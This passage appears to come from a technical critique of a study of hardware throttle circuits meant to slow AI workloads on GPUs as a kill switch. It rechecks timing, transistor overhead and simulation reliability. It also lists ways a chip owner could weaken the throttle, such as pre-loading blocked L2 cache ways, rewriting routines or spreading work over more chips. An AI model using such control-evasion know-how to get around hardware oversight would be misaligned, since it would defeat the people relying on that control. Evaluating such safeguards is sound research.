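The circuits change setting in one tick, but programs take longer to settle at their new speed. Prefill settled within about 5,000 ticks after a cut in shared-memory ports and within 7,000 after a cut in L2 responses. After the deepest cut in L2 ways, it took about 80,000. The paper equates 80,000 ticks with about 50 milliseconds on an A100 running at 1,410 MHz, but at that speed they take 57 microseconds, roughly a thousandth as long.

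The cut in L2 ways is slower because the circuit doesn't erase the data already in the blocked ways. That data stays valid and readable, and nothing pushes it out because the cache no longer puts new data there. An owner who expected a cut could fill those ways beforehand with up to 35 MB of data that the model reuses often, to avoid some of the slowdown. Erasing the blocked ways would prevent this, but Ma and Forzani left that out to keep the circuit simple.

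The paper argues that software can't get around the limits because the multiplication routines it tested already adapt to the available resources. It didn't test routines rewritten for a throttled chip. An owner could also run a smaller model, which the paper counts as a success for the throttle, or spread the work over more chips.

### Redoing the flip-flop count

The L2 cache consists of slices that each handle their own requests. Ma and Forzani count 40 of them (they call them banks) and put a copy of each L2 circuit in every slice:

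| Circuit | Calculation | Flip-flops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 ways | 16 ways × 8 settings × 40 slices | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | (11-bit counter + 256-bit buffer) × 40 | 10,680 |
| L2 responses | (3-bit counter + 1 credit + 256-bit buffer) × 40 | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory ports | No storage needed | 0 |
| Total | | 26,200 |

The paper gives the first figure as 5,120 "per level", but the calculation already includes all eight settings. At twenty to thirty transistors each, the 26,200 flip-flops take 0.5 to 0.8 million transistors, or about 0.001% of the A100's 54.2 billion. A real A100 has 80 slices, according to course slides from the University of Illinois. That would double the number of flip-flops and raise their share of the transistors to 0.002 or 0.003%.

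The port limiter needs gates but no flip-flops. Malek (2026) designed it in a hardware description language in *The AI Kill Switch*, but the later paper gives no gate count. Combining and masking 32 possible requests to each of 32 banks takes about 2,000 simple gates, and choosing between the requests takes more. At perhaps 50,000 transistors per core, the limiters in the A100's 108 cores would total about 5 million, several times as many as the other three circuits combined.

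The latency circuit is probably too small for its job. Its buffer holds one request per slice, so a second request to the same slice has to wait until the first one's full delay is over. With a delay of 1,600 ticks, the 40 slices could deliver only about 5 GB a second, even at 128 bytes per request. The A100's HBM delivers 1,555 GB a second, so decode would slow by far more than the simulated 80%. The simulation therefore seems to let many delayed requests overlap. A buffer that could accept a new request in every slice on every tick would need 16 million bits. In SRAM, that is about 100 million transistors, or 0.2% of the A100, which is still small but far more than the published count.

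### How reliable the results are

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, compared a recent version of Accel-Sim with real GPUs. Its predicted run times for language-model operations were off by 40% on average, and by 57% for the 11 operations that depended most on memory. Some of this error should cancel out when the throttled and unthrottled runs come from the same simulator. An 80% loss is probably too large for the remaining error to explain, but the 3% figures show only that the effect is small.

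Ma and Forzani expect similar results on newer GPUs, though they didn't simulate any. The H100 has a unit that moves data to the matrix units more efficiently, but the data still passes through the L2 cache. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) found that Nvidia's later B200 also has a partitioned L2 cache. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that the size of each effect and the best limit may vary from chip to chip.

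The study reports no synthesis results for the four circuits and no power measurements. It also leaves the trigger and the circuit that would verify it to other work. That circuit could, for example, check a signature, as a licence-checking block does. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, designed a verification circuit that uses a stored secret key. According to Forzani, it takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's area and needs about 1,376 ticks per trigger. Neither figure includes the system that decides when a model has become dangerous, which is by far the harder part.

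### An estimate for the H100

An inactive throttle burdens the chip's owner very little, while an active one is meant to be a heavy burden, so the table lists the two states separately. The table assumes 96 L2 slices on the full die, the number Wang and colleagues found on the H20, a chip of the same generation with the same 60 MB of L2 cache. The second column is for a latency circuit with enough SRAM to handle overlapping requests.

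| | Circuits as published | With overlapping requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added transistors | about 9 million | up to 250 million |
| Transistor overhead | 0.01% | up to 0.3% |
| Extra HBM | None | None |
| Speed lost while inactive | at most 0.7% | at most 0.7% |
| Delay at g = 1.4 while inactive | at most 0.3 months | at most 0.3 months |
| Speed lost at the deepest cut | Not simulated for latency | up to 80% |
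| Delay at g = 1.4 at the deepest cut | Not simulated for latency | up to 4.8 years |

The 0.7% loss would apply to a program that spends all its time waiting for the cache, if the two new buffers each added one tick to every L2 access even when the throttle is off. An L2 read on the H20 takes at least 276 ticks, so two more ticks would lengthen it by 0.7%. If requests could bypass the buffers, the loss would be close to zero. An active throttle would also raise the energy used for each answer, because a GPU draws some power even while its cores wait for data.
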